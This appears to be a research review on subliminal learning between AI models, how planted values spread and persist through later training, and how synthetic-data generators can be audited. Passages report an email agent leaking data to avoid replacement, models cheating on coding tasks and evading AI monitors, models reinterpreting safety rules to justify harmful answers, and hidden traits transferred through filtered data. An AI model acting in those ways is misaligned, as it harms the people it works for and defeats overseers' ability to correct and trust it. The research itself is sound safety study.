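Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the objection that the filter missed something in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which ones go with which trait. The team had also read many examples and asked other models to classify them, without reliably finding the trait. This is convincing for numbers but less so for written reasoning, where there are more ways to hint at a trait.

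Changing the student provides better evidence. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists contained an ordinary hint about owls, Qwen should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general pattern, though the figures for individual animals differed somewhat.

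### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that fits these results. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student away from what the teacher learned.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output on the chosen inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The argument then takes four steps:

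1. The teacher's outputs on those inputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$.
2. The student takes one gradient step to shrink the squared difference. Its weights change by $\Delta_S$, which is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta_T$.
3. The overlap between the two changes is therefore proportional to a sum of squares, which can't be negative:

$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\;\propto\;\|J\Delta_T\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

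4. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step towards preferring owls, it points in the direction that raises that preference fastest. A student step that doesn't point against it can't lower the preference.

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its preference for owls is $3a+b$, and its output on number prompts is $a-2b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 0.03 and $b$ by 0.01, so its number output rises by 0.01. The student is trained only to match that rise. The most direct way is to raise $a$ a little and lower $b$ by twice as much, say by 0.001 and 0.002. Lowering $b$ reduces the student's owl preference by 0.002, but raising $a$ increases it by 0.003, so it still rises by 0.001.

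Suppose a different student has the same number output but an owl preference of $-3a+b$. The same step lowers its preference by 0.005. Without shared weights, the theorem does not guarantee which way the preference will move.

Even with shared weights, the overlap can be zero. If the number output were $a-3b$, the teacher's training would leave it unchanged and the student would learn nothing. The proof also assumes that both steps are small and that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly. In the owl experiment, the student instead takes many steps on sampled and filtered numbers, and the teacher's weights haven't changed because its preference comes from a prompt.

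Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain the prompted case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to the teacher without any prompt, the student acquired the preference. During training, the student had learned a closely matching vector.

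### From one step to thousands

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the theorem's one-step effect lasts through a full training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

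The student never saw a digit or a label, yet it read digits correctly 55% of the time on average, where guessing gives 10%. Its training steps were only slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit reading. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that lay along that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before.

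Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The exact guarantee holds for a single step, but only part of it holds over many steps because the weights drift. They also show that the number of spare outputs the student can copy limits transfer.

Ordinary outputs may reveal much less than spare outputs. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then retrained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the original network and learned only from the teacher's outputs on digits. In a narrow network of the simplest type, the student made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. Wider networks of this type passed on less, and convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost nothing.

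### Can it cross between different models?

The theorem shows that shared weights are enough to push a student model toward its teacher, but not that they are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) nonetheless states that subliminal learning requires shared weights, a conclusion that the theorem and the failed Qwen transfer had seemed to support.

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small models whose history is known. Some Pythia models began pretraining (the first, long stage of training on text) from the same random weights but read the text in a different order. Others began from different weights. The released models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights actually had the same ones, so the team trained its own.

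"Initial weights" here means the random weights a model has before pretraining. The theorem is about the weights just before fine-tuning, which match only if teacher and student are copies of the same finished model. Tang and colleagues' cross-model results are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they contradict the stronger claim people drew from it.

The team trained teachers to prefer an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained students on the filtered lists under many settings. It trained controls on numbers written by the original models. The last column below gives the median percentage-point rise in the probability of naming the target animal, compared with a control trained under the same settings.

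| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
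| OLMo: different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians include only runs that beat the highest-scoring control. The 35.3-point median covers nearly all the same-model runs, but the 0.8-point median covers only 19% of the runs with different initial weights and data order. The typical rise across all of those runs was probably smaller than 0.8 points, so the table, if anything, understates the gap between the two cases.

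Tang and colleagues chose this measure to find out whether transfer between different models happens at all, since few students should beat every control by luck. When they randomly shuffled the labels "treated" and "control", the count for the pairs that differed in both respects stayed below about 590 in 95% of shuffles. The real count was 5,010, so the effect is real, though usually tiny. The largest rise among those 5,010 was 61 points.

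Shared initial weights also seem less important in the OLMo rows. Changing them weakened the effect no more than changing the training text did. The effect was 9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 with an entirely different one, a much narrower gap than in Pythia.

Larger chat models show similarly mixed results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, though smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

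In a second type of experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student continued ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and all the students in these comparisons scored above their controls. But the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear", even where nobody would mention a bear. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training score eliminated almost all the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this signal therefore came from the probabilities of animal names, even though the text was not about animals.

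Researchers also disagree about which training methods the effect depends on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small add-on modules instead of the whole network. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's updates separately. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia without either, so neither is always required, although both may matter in larger models.

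### What the numbers carry

How often each number appears can carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 replies. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any link to the prompt. Training Pythia on these artificial lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect across four preferences. Training OLMo on them produced 5 to 36%, though the team tested only a preference for elephants in that model.

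Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, most of the effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 nano, and another team found the same in Qwen and Gemma. The signal seems to vary in location between models, so a test designed for one may miss it in another.

The results are similar for models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov trained teachers to choose pictures of a particular animal. Each teacher then counted the geometric shapes in an unrelated image and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The team kept only images that both the biased teacher and a control teacher had counted correctly, so the two teachers' students saw the same images with different numbers.

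The largest effect was for pandas. Choosing among six animals, the biased teacher's student picked the panda 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control student. In that test, the teachers had written their numbers by always taking the most likely valid option. When they sampled the numbers at random instead, the difference shrank from 9.92 percentage points to 1.58. A test with facial features such as beards and hats found increases of 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

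These effects are small compared with the preferences of the teachers, which chose their target almost every time. But the biased and control data would have been hard to tell apart. In one lion dataset, the two teachers wrote the same number in 69% of positions, and the overall frequencies were almost identical.

### What this means for filtering

A content filter checks what each example mentions. None of the lists in these experiments mentions owls, so the filter has nothing to remove. Even a developer who knows that a teacher has an unwanted trait can't make the teacher's data safe by removing every mention of the trait, especially for a student built on the same model.

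Filtering alone can even create a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a small Llama model on lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model involved. They estimated how learning to predict each number would affect the model's favourite animal, then excluded 27% of the numbers from the training loss. Excluding numbers that pushed against elephants raised the share of "elephant" answers from 17% to 80%, while excluding a random 27% changed little. An ordinary filter wouldn't choose numbers this way, and the numbers that had to be excluded differed from one model to the next.

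These experiments don't show that every generated dataset passes on all of its teacher's values. Researchers planted nearly all of these traits on purpose, and most were as simple as a favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this, and Hatami and colleagues warn that biases which arise naturally may transfer differently. Some planted preferences don't pass at all. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering vectors failed to change the model's favourite, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

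The trait that transfers may also be vaguer than a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the animal or colour in the teacher's prompt, even when the prompt said the teacher hated it. Those students rarely named it when asked for their favourite. *Beyond Owls* (2026), by contrast, reports the transfer of a skill. A teacher that had practised letter counting answered Alpaca's everyday instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student stayed at 26.6%, the same level as the original model.

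Developers are most exposed when they train a model on data written by another copy of it, which is common. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on its own answers, their method had the same structure as the owl experiment, including the deleted prompt. The visible reasoning in those answers is probably enough to explain the model's better behaviour, but some of the improvement could have come through patterns that nobody can read. In that case, the patterns would have passed on behaviour the team wanted. Oskar Hollinsworth of FAR.AI, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Live Science that he worries about malicious behaviour being passed on this way, and thinks that at the largest AI companies it is more likely to happen by accident than through misuse.

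## When does a copied choice become a general value, and can later training undo it?

A student model that names owls as its favourite animal has picked up one answer to one kind of question. An inherited choice matters more if it spreads to situations the data never covered, and if it survives later training. In 2026 several teams tested this by planting preferences in language models, then measuring how far the preferences spread and how hard they were to remove.

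### One set of cheeses, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, one copy preferred affordable things when asked about art, transport or fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

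The cheese transcripts couldn't have determined which value the model learned, because the preferred cheeses are both cheap and typical of America. "Prefer what people can afford", "prefer what is American" and "prefer these particular cheeses" all predict the same answers and so get the same training score, just as "left" and "close to home" do for the robot arm.

The difference came from what the team trained each copy on before the cheese transcripts: model-written documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. One spec justified the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. The team calls this stage *model spec midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples strengthened a value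 they never mention. If a developer reuses another company's dataset, the model could likewise learn a different value from the one the dataset's author intended, depending on what the model had already learned.

The team then tried the method on a more serious problem, using a test similar to Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail scenario. In the test, an email agent faces replacement and can protect itself by, for example, leaking company data. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler than the test. Each was a single question and answer with no emails or tools.

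Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A strong baseline that skipped the documents but fine-tuned on answers with written reasoning about the spec reached 48% and 14%. Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do about as well. But at the largest amounts of fine-tuning data, both methods brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero. Either the documents mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, or the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference.

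Li and colleagues also compared three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave the rules alone, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions. They differed more in what the team calls policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

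### How 164 examples reversed a preference

These results depend on fine-tuning data that never contradict the intended value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples contradict it. They invented a world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives priority to, for example, crews that have had less work that year.

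The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. The team then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, while a copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The cheese result therefore holds in a much larger model.

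Next, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, replacing 2% of the profit-trained model's examples with pro-charter ones cut its preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

So few examples had such an effect partly because the other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well and push the model towards neither. "Pick the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 assignments, while "follow the charter" fails on 164, so the first gets a better training score. A data generator that makes an error in one of every fifty examples could have the same effect, provided that the errors all favour the same motive and the other examples fit both. The evidence comes mostly from one simple task and single training runs.

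The model's conversation didn't reveal the change. Asked about the charter, it still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

Documents alone were also a weak way to teach specific rules. The charter has seven clauses, and in another experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. After training on the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, while a control model trained on unrelated text followed them 19% of the time. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions.

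### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The opinions in a generated dataset will rarely be unanimous. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's leaning depends on the mix of opinions in its training data. They chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups of Americans differ, with the groups defined by party, education or religion. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and held out the rest. For each pair of groups, they built eleven datasets, in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

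They trained three base models (Llama, Qwen and OLMo, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) using combinations of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In GRPO, the model produces eight answers, and training reinforces those that score above their average.

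All five paths began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, two continued with one of the other two methods, and two continued with both, one in each order.

The *agreement score* is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, among those that match either group:

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The *amplification score* is how much further the agreement score lies from an even split than the training mixture does. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, the fine-tuned Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the unbalanced mixtures, the three models and the three pairs of groups.

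| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 |
| Then preference optimisation | +17 | −7 |
| Then reinforcement learning | +9 | −8 |
| Then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning | +4 | −10 |
| Then reinforcement learning, then preference optimisation | +13 | −9 |

All five paths exaggerated the imbalance on covered questions, and only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and group went the other way. On uncovered questions, the models' answers still shifted towards the group that dominated the data, but the scores were negative because the shift was smaller than the mixture would suggest.

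Some of the amplification comes from counting only the model's likeliest answer. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 60% would score 1.0, because the Democratic answer would always be the likeliest. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all for supervised fine-tuning, but did not disappear. Adding five times as many general-knowledge questions to the training data reduced it only slightly. Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering worked better and brought their answers roughly in line with the mixture.

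A more serious problem appeared when the team reversed the order of the answer options. In most cases the effect flipped, so that more Democratic training data made the answers more Republican. The models had partly learned to pick certain option numbers rather than favour certain opinions. This is the same kind of test as remounting the robot arm, and here the behaviour largely followed the surface feature, the option number. This result also weakens the evidence from uncovered questions. On the covered religion questions, for instance, one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a tendency to choose high numbers could look like a religious leaning.

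### Why some methods keep the old leaning

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can remove a preference. They started with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then varied the mixture in the last stage of training.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning, with a last-stage mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, restored balance in every case. The same was true of Qwen and OLMo. The theory predicts this because a policy scores best when it matches the new data, whatever the model had learned before.

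Direct preference optimisation builds on the model's old leaning. By the formula given earlier for preference training, the ideal result multiplies the old odds of an answer by the odds in the new data, raised to the power $1/\beta$. In a balanced dataset those odds are 1, so the ideal result is no change. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, so a mixture that is 60% Democratic multiplies the odds of a Democratic answer by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. After training on this mixture, a model that had given the Republican answer 99% of the time would still give it 63% of the time. A 70% mixture would reverse its leaning.

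The experiment's results were close to this. Models trained on balanced data stayed near their starting point. The model first trained only on Republican answers kept its leaning until the share of Democratic answers in the last stage reached 70%, which left it roughly balanced.

A different weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reinforce answers the model produces. If a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time, all eight of its attempts will be Republican in about 92% of cases ($0.99^8$), leaving almost no difference between them to reward. The Llama model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after reinforcement learning that rewarded only Democratic ones.

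Combining the two later methods made removal harder still. When preference optimisation came before reinforcement learning, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never regained balance with any final mixture. In the opposite order, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. These models had two stages of slanted training instead of one before the attempt at removal, which may partly explain why removal was harder. The path that exaggerated new data least also preserved an old leaning most strongly. Both results would follow if the last stage of that path changes the model very little.

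*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that, with widely used training datasets, supervised fine-tuning generally set a model's values and later preference optimisation rarely changed them.

### Corrected models that change back

Two models with the same leaning can differ in how easily they lose it. Liu and colleagues gave 297 versions of Llama different training histories, then pushed each towards the opinions of the group it agreed with less. They measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers on the model's own side that switched to the other.

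Prompts changed answers mostly in models whose first training stage had been balanced. An instruction to ignore the question and give the other group's answer flipped 33% of those models' answers, compared with 5% to 7% for models that had started with a clear leaning, whether later training had kept or changed that leaning.

Changing the weights gave a different result. Halving the weight changes from the last stage of training flipped only 2% of answers in models that had kept their first leaning, but 32% in models whose leaning had changed. Further fine-tuning on just 40 examples from the other side also flipped fewer answers in models that had kept their first leaning (26% in OLMo and 20% in Qwen) than in models whose leaning had changed (64% and 55%). A developer who corrects a model's leaning may therefore find that it withstands hostile prompts, then see the old leaning return after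 a customer fine-tunes the model on something else. This test doesn't show how often unrelated fine-tuning would have that effect, because its 40 examples favoured the old side.

### Leanings passed on through ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues also used the slanted Llama models as teachers. Pairs of teachers with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, which covered filling in a missing word, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller student models on those answers. The training data contained no opinion questions.

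On average, students of opposite teachers leaned in opposite directions relative to each other for every student model, test set and training path, but the effect was small. On the covered opinion questions, agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points between the teachers, but only 3.6 between the Llama students, 1.5 between the Qwen students and 5.6 between the OLMo students. On uncovered questions, the teachers differed by 29 points and the students by 1.0 to 3.8.

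Two of the three students came from other model families, which is a further sign that subliminal learning can cross weakly between models. But the option numbers may explain some of the transfer. In the missing-word test, where the options were "1" and "2", one pair of teachers differed by 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". A habit of picking certain numbers can't be the whole explanation, because preferences also passed through the general-knowledge test, which used letters, and the mathematics answers, which were free text.

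### When later training rewards the opposite

The later training in these experiments was not designed to work against a rule the developer cared about. Khursheed and colleagues tested that harder case with the gpt-oss-20b models they had trained on three constitutions. In the first experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalise answers to the same requests in plain form.

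Halfway through training, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. When training also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was about as slow to change, so that rule did not cause the delay.

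The constitution did affect how the models justified their answers. 92% of their harmful answers included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Only 34% of the original model's harmful answers included such reasoning, and many had no justification at all. The training had apparently kept the rule but narrowed what it covered. Putting the constitution back into the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect remained.

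The second experiment trained the models on programming tasks they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on a separate coding benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. But on short tasks unlike the training, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the constitution-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model. On one coding benchmark, AI monitors caught fewer of their cheats, mainly because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

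The constitutions also contained two harmless preferences, for six listed cheeses and for America. The cheese preference mostly survived later training, but the preference for American companies often faded, even when training did not reward choosing against it. In control runs without harmful requests rewritten as maths, the models still chose the listed cheese at least 90% of the time, but chose the American company anywhere from 19% to 89% of the time. One constitution gave loyalty to America as the reason for liking the cheeses, but it did not consistently preserve either preference better than the other constitutions did. A narrow choice can apparently outlast the general value meant to explain it.

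The reasons behind the rules again made little difference. They did make a difference in Li and colleagues' comparison, where nothing rewarded breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model, and larger models may hold up better. They also gave each version only one round of constitution training and used a deliberately artificial reward.

### Which choices spread and last

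A reason seems to help a choice spread if consistent examples accompany it, but without such examples the effect of documents can fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a model similar in size to o4-mini that trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another that trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or agent tasks. Unlike Li and colleagues' models, neither had trained on conversations demonstrating the good behaviour after training on the documents.

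What the model already associates with the choice also matters. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented cheating on tasks as acceptable, hoping that a model which later learned to cheat would not misbehave in other ways. The models described cheating favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. The documents had failed to break an existing link between cheating and bad character. Jose and Stastny found that such documents steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but not when they have to override an old one.

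Whether a choice lasts depends mainly on whether later training involves the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, which did not reward the opposite behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also build durable traits when it rewards them directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios, and the gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

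By these standards, a generator's arbitrary habits are likely to last. Every path in the shelf example goes left, and later training that rewards only delivered cups would not favor another route. It is less clear what the robot has learned from those paths, because they fit "go left" and "stay close to home" equally well. If Baines and colleagues' result carries over to robots, a couple of hundred paths recorded with the home position on the right could be enough to determine which of the two the robot learns.

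## How can a generator and its data be audited before training?

An engineer who finds an unwanted preference in generated data can change a setting and generate the data again. After training, the same preference can persist through several rounds of correction, as the political leanings in Liu and colleagues' models did. The first step in auditing data before training is to record everything that shaped it. The auditor then changes or checks each item to find out whether the task required it.

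### Recording the generator

The record needs at least these six items:

| Item | What to write down | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Cost terms and weights, or the constitution | Set one weight to zero, or remove one principle, and regenerate |
| Information | Everything the generator could read | Change something the learner can't observe |
| Sampling | Search method, starting points, seed examples | Rerun with a different method or different seeds |
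| Filters | Each rule, and the examples it removed | Compare discarded examples with kept ones |
| Prompts | Every instruction, including any deleted before training | Reword or remove one instruction |
| Version | The exact software release or model | Regenerate a sample with another version |

If changing a setting alters the examples but not how often they succeed, the task did not require the original setting. But changing one setting at a time can miss a bias with two causes. If the rest position and the search's starting path both favour the left, the planner may keep going left after an engineer changes only one of them.

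Existing documentation schemes cover only part of this record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. Its questions cover what mechanism collected the data, how the dataset's creators validated that mechanism, how they sampled, and whether they saved the raw data. A team could answer all of these for the shelf dataset ("a motion planner, checked in simulation") without mentioning the rest position. No question covers the generator's objective, its prompts or the information it used. Gebru and colleagues also say they don't intend datasheets to track provenance or versions.

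*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a template from Google with 31 themes, including filtering criteria, the data pipeline and known correlations or skews. Again, the themes do not explicitly include a generating model's objective or prompts, probably because both schemes date from before model-written training data became common.

Filling in a card can reveal problems. One card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels in an image dataset were "unknown", which led reviewers to ask how the annotators had chosen labels. But teams also copied finished cards from similar datasets, which spread errors. Questions about the reasons for a decision were the hardest, because people had to put into words what they knew only implicitly. A saved configuration file helps because it contains the 0.1 weight even if nobody thought of the weight as a decision.

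European law now requires a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to name the publicly available models that generated its synthetic data, and to give some information about any others. These requirements are set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The company doesn't have to publish the prompts, filters or objectives. The template's section on synthetic data excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so a company may not have to mention an AI judge that only discards examples.

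Some researchers record more than these schemes require. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) names the model that wrote its data and describes the prompts, the generation settings and the filter, which removed texts that were far too short or too long. Readers can therefore learn that the synthetic textbooks were written for grade-school pupils, college students, experts and general readers. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards", which document a prompt and any data or examples placed in it. The paper applies them to systems that turn numbers into text, such as reports on football players, but a similar card could accompany a prompt that generates training data.

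### Measuring where the actions vary

For robot data, an auditor can map action entropy across the workspace. Zhu and colleagues couldn't calculate it directly, because they had only samples of what each planner would do. They instead measured how the cylinder moved. They divided the workspace into 5 cm squares and sorted the cylinder's direction of travel over 60 time steps into 16 equal sectors. The entropy in a square is

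$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{16}p_b\log_{16}p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of movements through the square that head into sector $b$. The result is 0 if every movement goes the same way, 0.25 if the movements split evenly between two sectors, and 1 if all 16 sectors are equally common.

High entropy is a sign that the data may be hard to learn from, as the RRT's data was. To find inherited choices, an auditor should also look for low entropy where the task allows alternatives. A planner that always goes left in front of the shelf has an entropy of 0, but so does a planner in a narrow corridor with only one way through. The auditor can tell these cases apart by blocking the usual route and running the planner again. If it finds another route that is almost as good by the planner's objective, the original choice was close to arbitrary.

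Entropy can be misleadingly low in squares with few recordings, because three movements can never give a value above 0.40. A dataset with many goals also needs a separate map for each group of similar goals, or differences in destination will look like indecision.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much closer to the goal each stretch of pushing brought the cylinder. They defined the distance to the goal as the metres left to move plus 0.2 times the radians left to turn. A push that moves the cylinder 5 cm closer but turns it half a radian the wrong way therefore counts as a step back (−0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05). With a weight of 0.05, the same push would count as progress. The audit's settings, such as this weight, are also choices that the task doesn't dictate.

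### Checking what the expert reacts to

In a simulator, an auditor can test whether an expert reacts to things the learner can't see. The auditor builds pairs of scenes that look identical to the learner's sensors, such as a parked van with and without a pedestrian hidden behind it. The expert drives through both, and the auditor compares its speed just before the pedestrian would come into view. If the expert averages 20 km/h with the pedestrian and 40 km/h without, it is using hidden information. If it averages 25 km/h in both, its caution is general and the learner can copy it.

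If only recordings are available, the auditor can train two models to predict the expert's actions, one from the learner's observations and the other from those observations plus the hidden information. If the second model predicts better on new recordings, the hidden information probably affected the expert. This test is less certain, because the first model may do worse only because it is bad at reading images. Once the auditor knows what the expert reacts to, a designer can restrict the expert's view, as LEAD did.

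For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to generate answers with and without the instructions that the developer plans to delete. The differences between the two sets of answers show what the student will learn from those instructions without seeing them.

### Comparing discarded attempts with kept ones

An auditor can see a filter's effect only if someone saved the data it removed. In the earlier shelf example, a success filter raised the left-hand share of runs from 60% to 69%. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would keep 540 of the 600 left-hand runs and 240 of the 400 right-hand ones.

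If each route falls into a single sector, filtering only lowers the entropy in front of the shelf from 0.24 to 0.22. The keep rates show the effect much more clearly, at 90% for the left and 60% for the right. With this many attempts, the 30-point difference has a standard error of under 3 points.

The engineer then watches the 160 discarded right-hand runs. In 120 of them, the robot delivered the cup, but its arm blocked the simulated camera and the success check failed. Counting those as successes brings the right-hand keep rate to 360 out of 400, or 90%, the same as on the left. The filter's extra lean towards the left therefore came from the camera. (If the real robot will use the same camera, a blocked view may be a good reason to go left.)

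The original 60–40 split must have arisen before the filter. The engineer sets the rest-position weight to zero and makes another 1,000 attempts. If about 500 now go each way, the weight caused the imbalance. If about 600 still go left, the engineer checks the search method and the map next.

An audit can also check whether filtering removed some starting points more often than others. For their cylinder data, Zhu and colleagues started the cylinder anywhere in a 0.4 by 0.7 metre area and discarded demonstrations in which it left a slightly larger area. The two areas share three of their four edges, so an RRT plan that started near one of those edges and moved the cylinder outwards would be removed. The kept demonstrations may therefore include too few of these starting points. Plotting where the discarded and kept demonstrations began would show whether they do.

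### From labelled pairs to principles

Preference data need different methods, because a label records which answer won but not why. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the usual order of constitutional training. They start with the labels and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to choose the same answers. Their method has five steps:

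1. A model sees a pair of answers and the label, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles, using embeddings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A model applies each principle to every pair, and says whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither.
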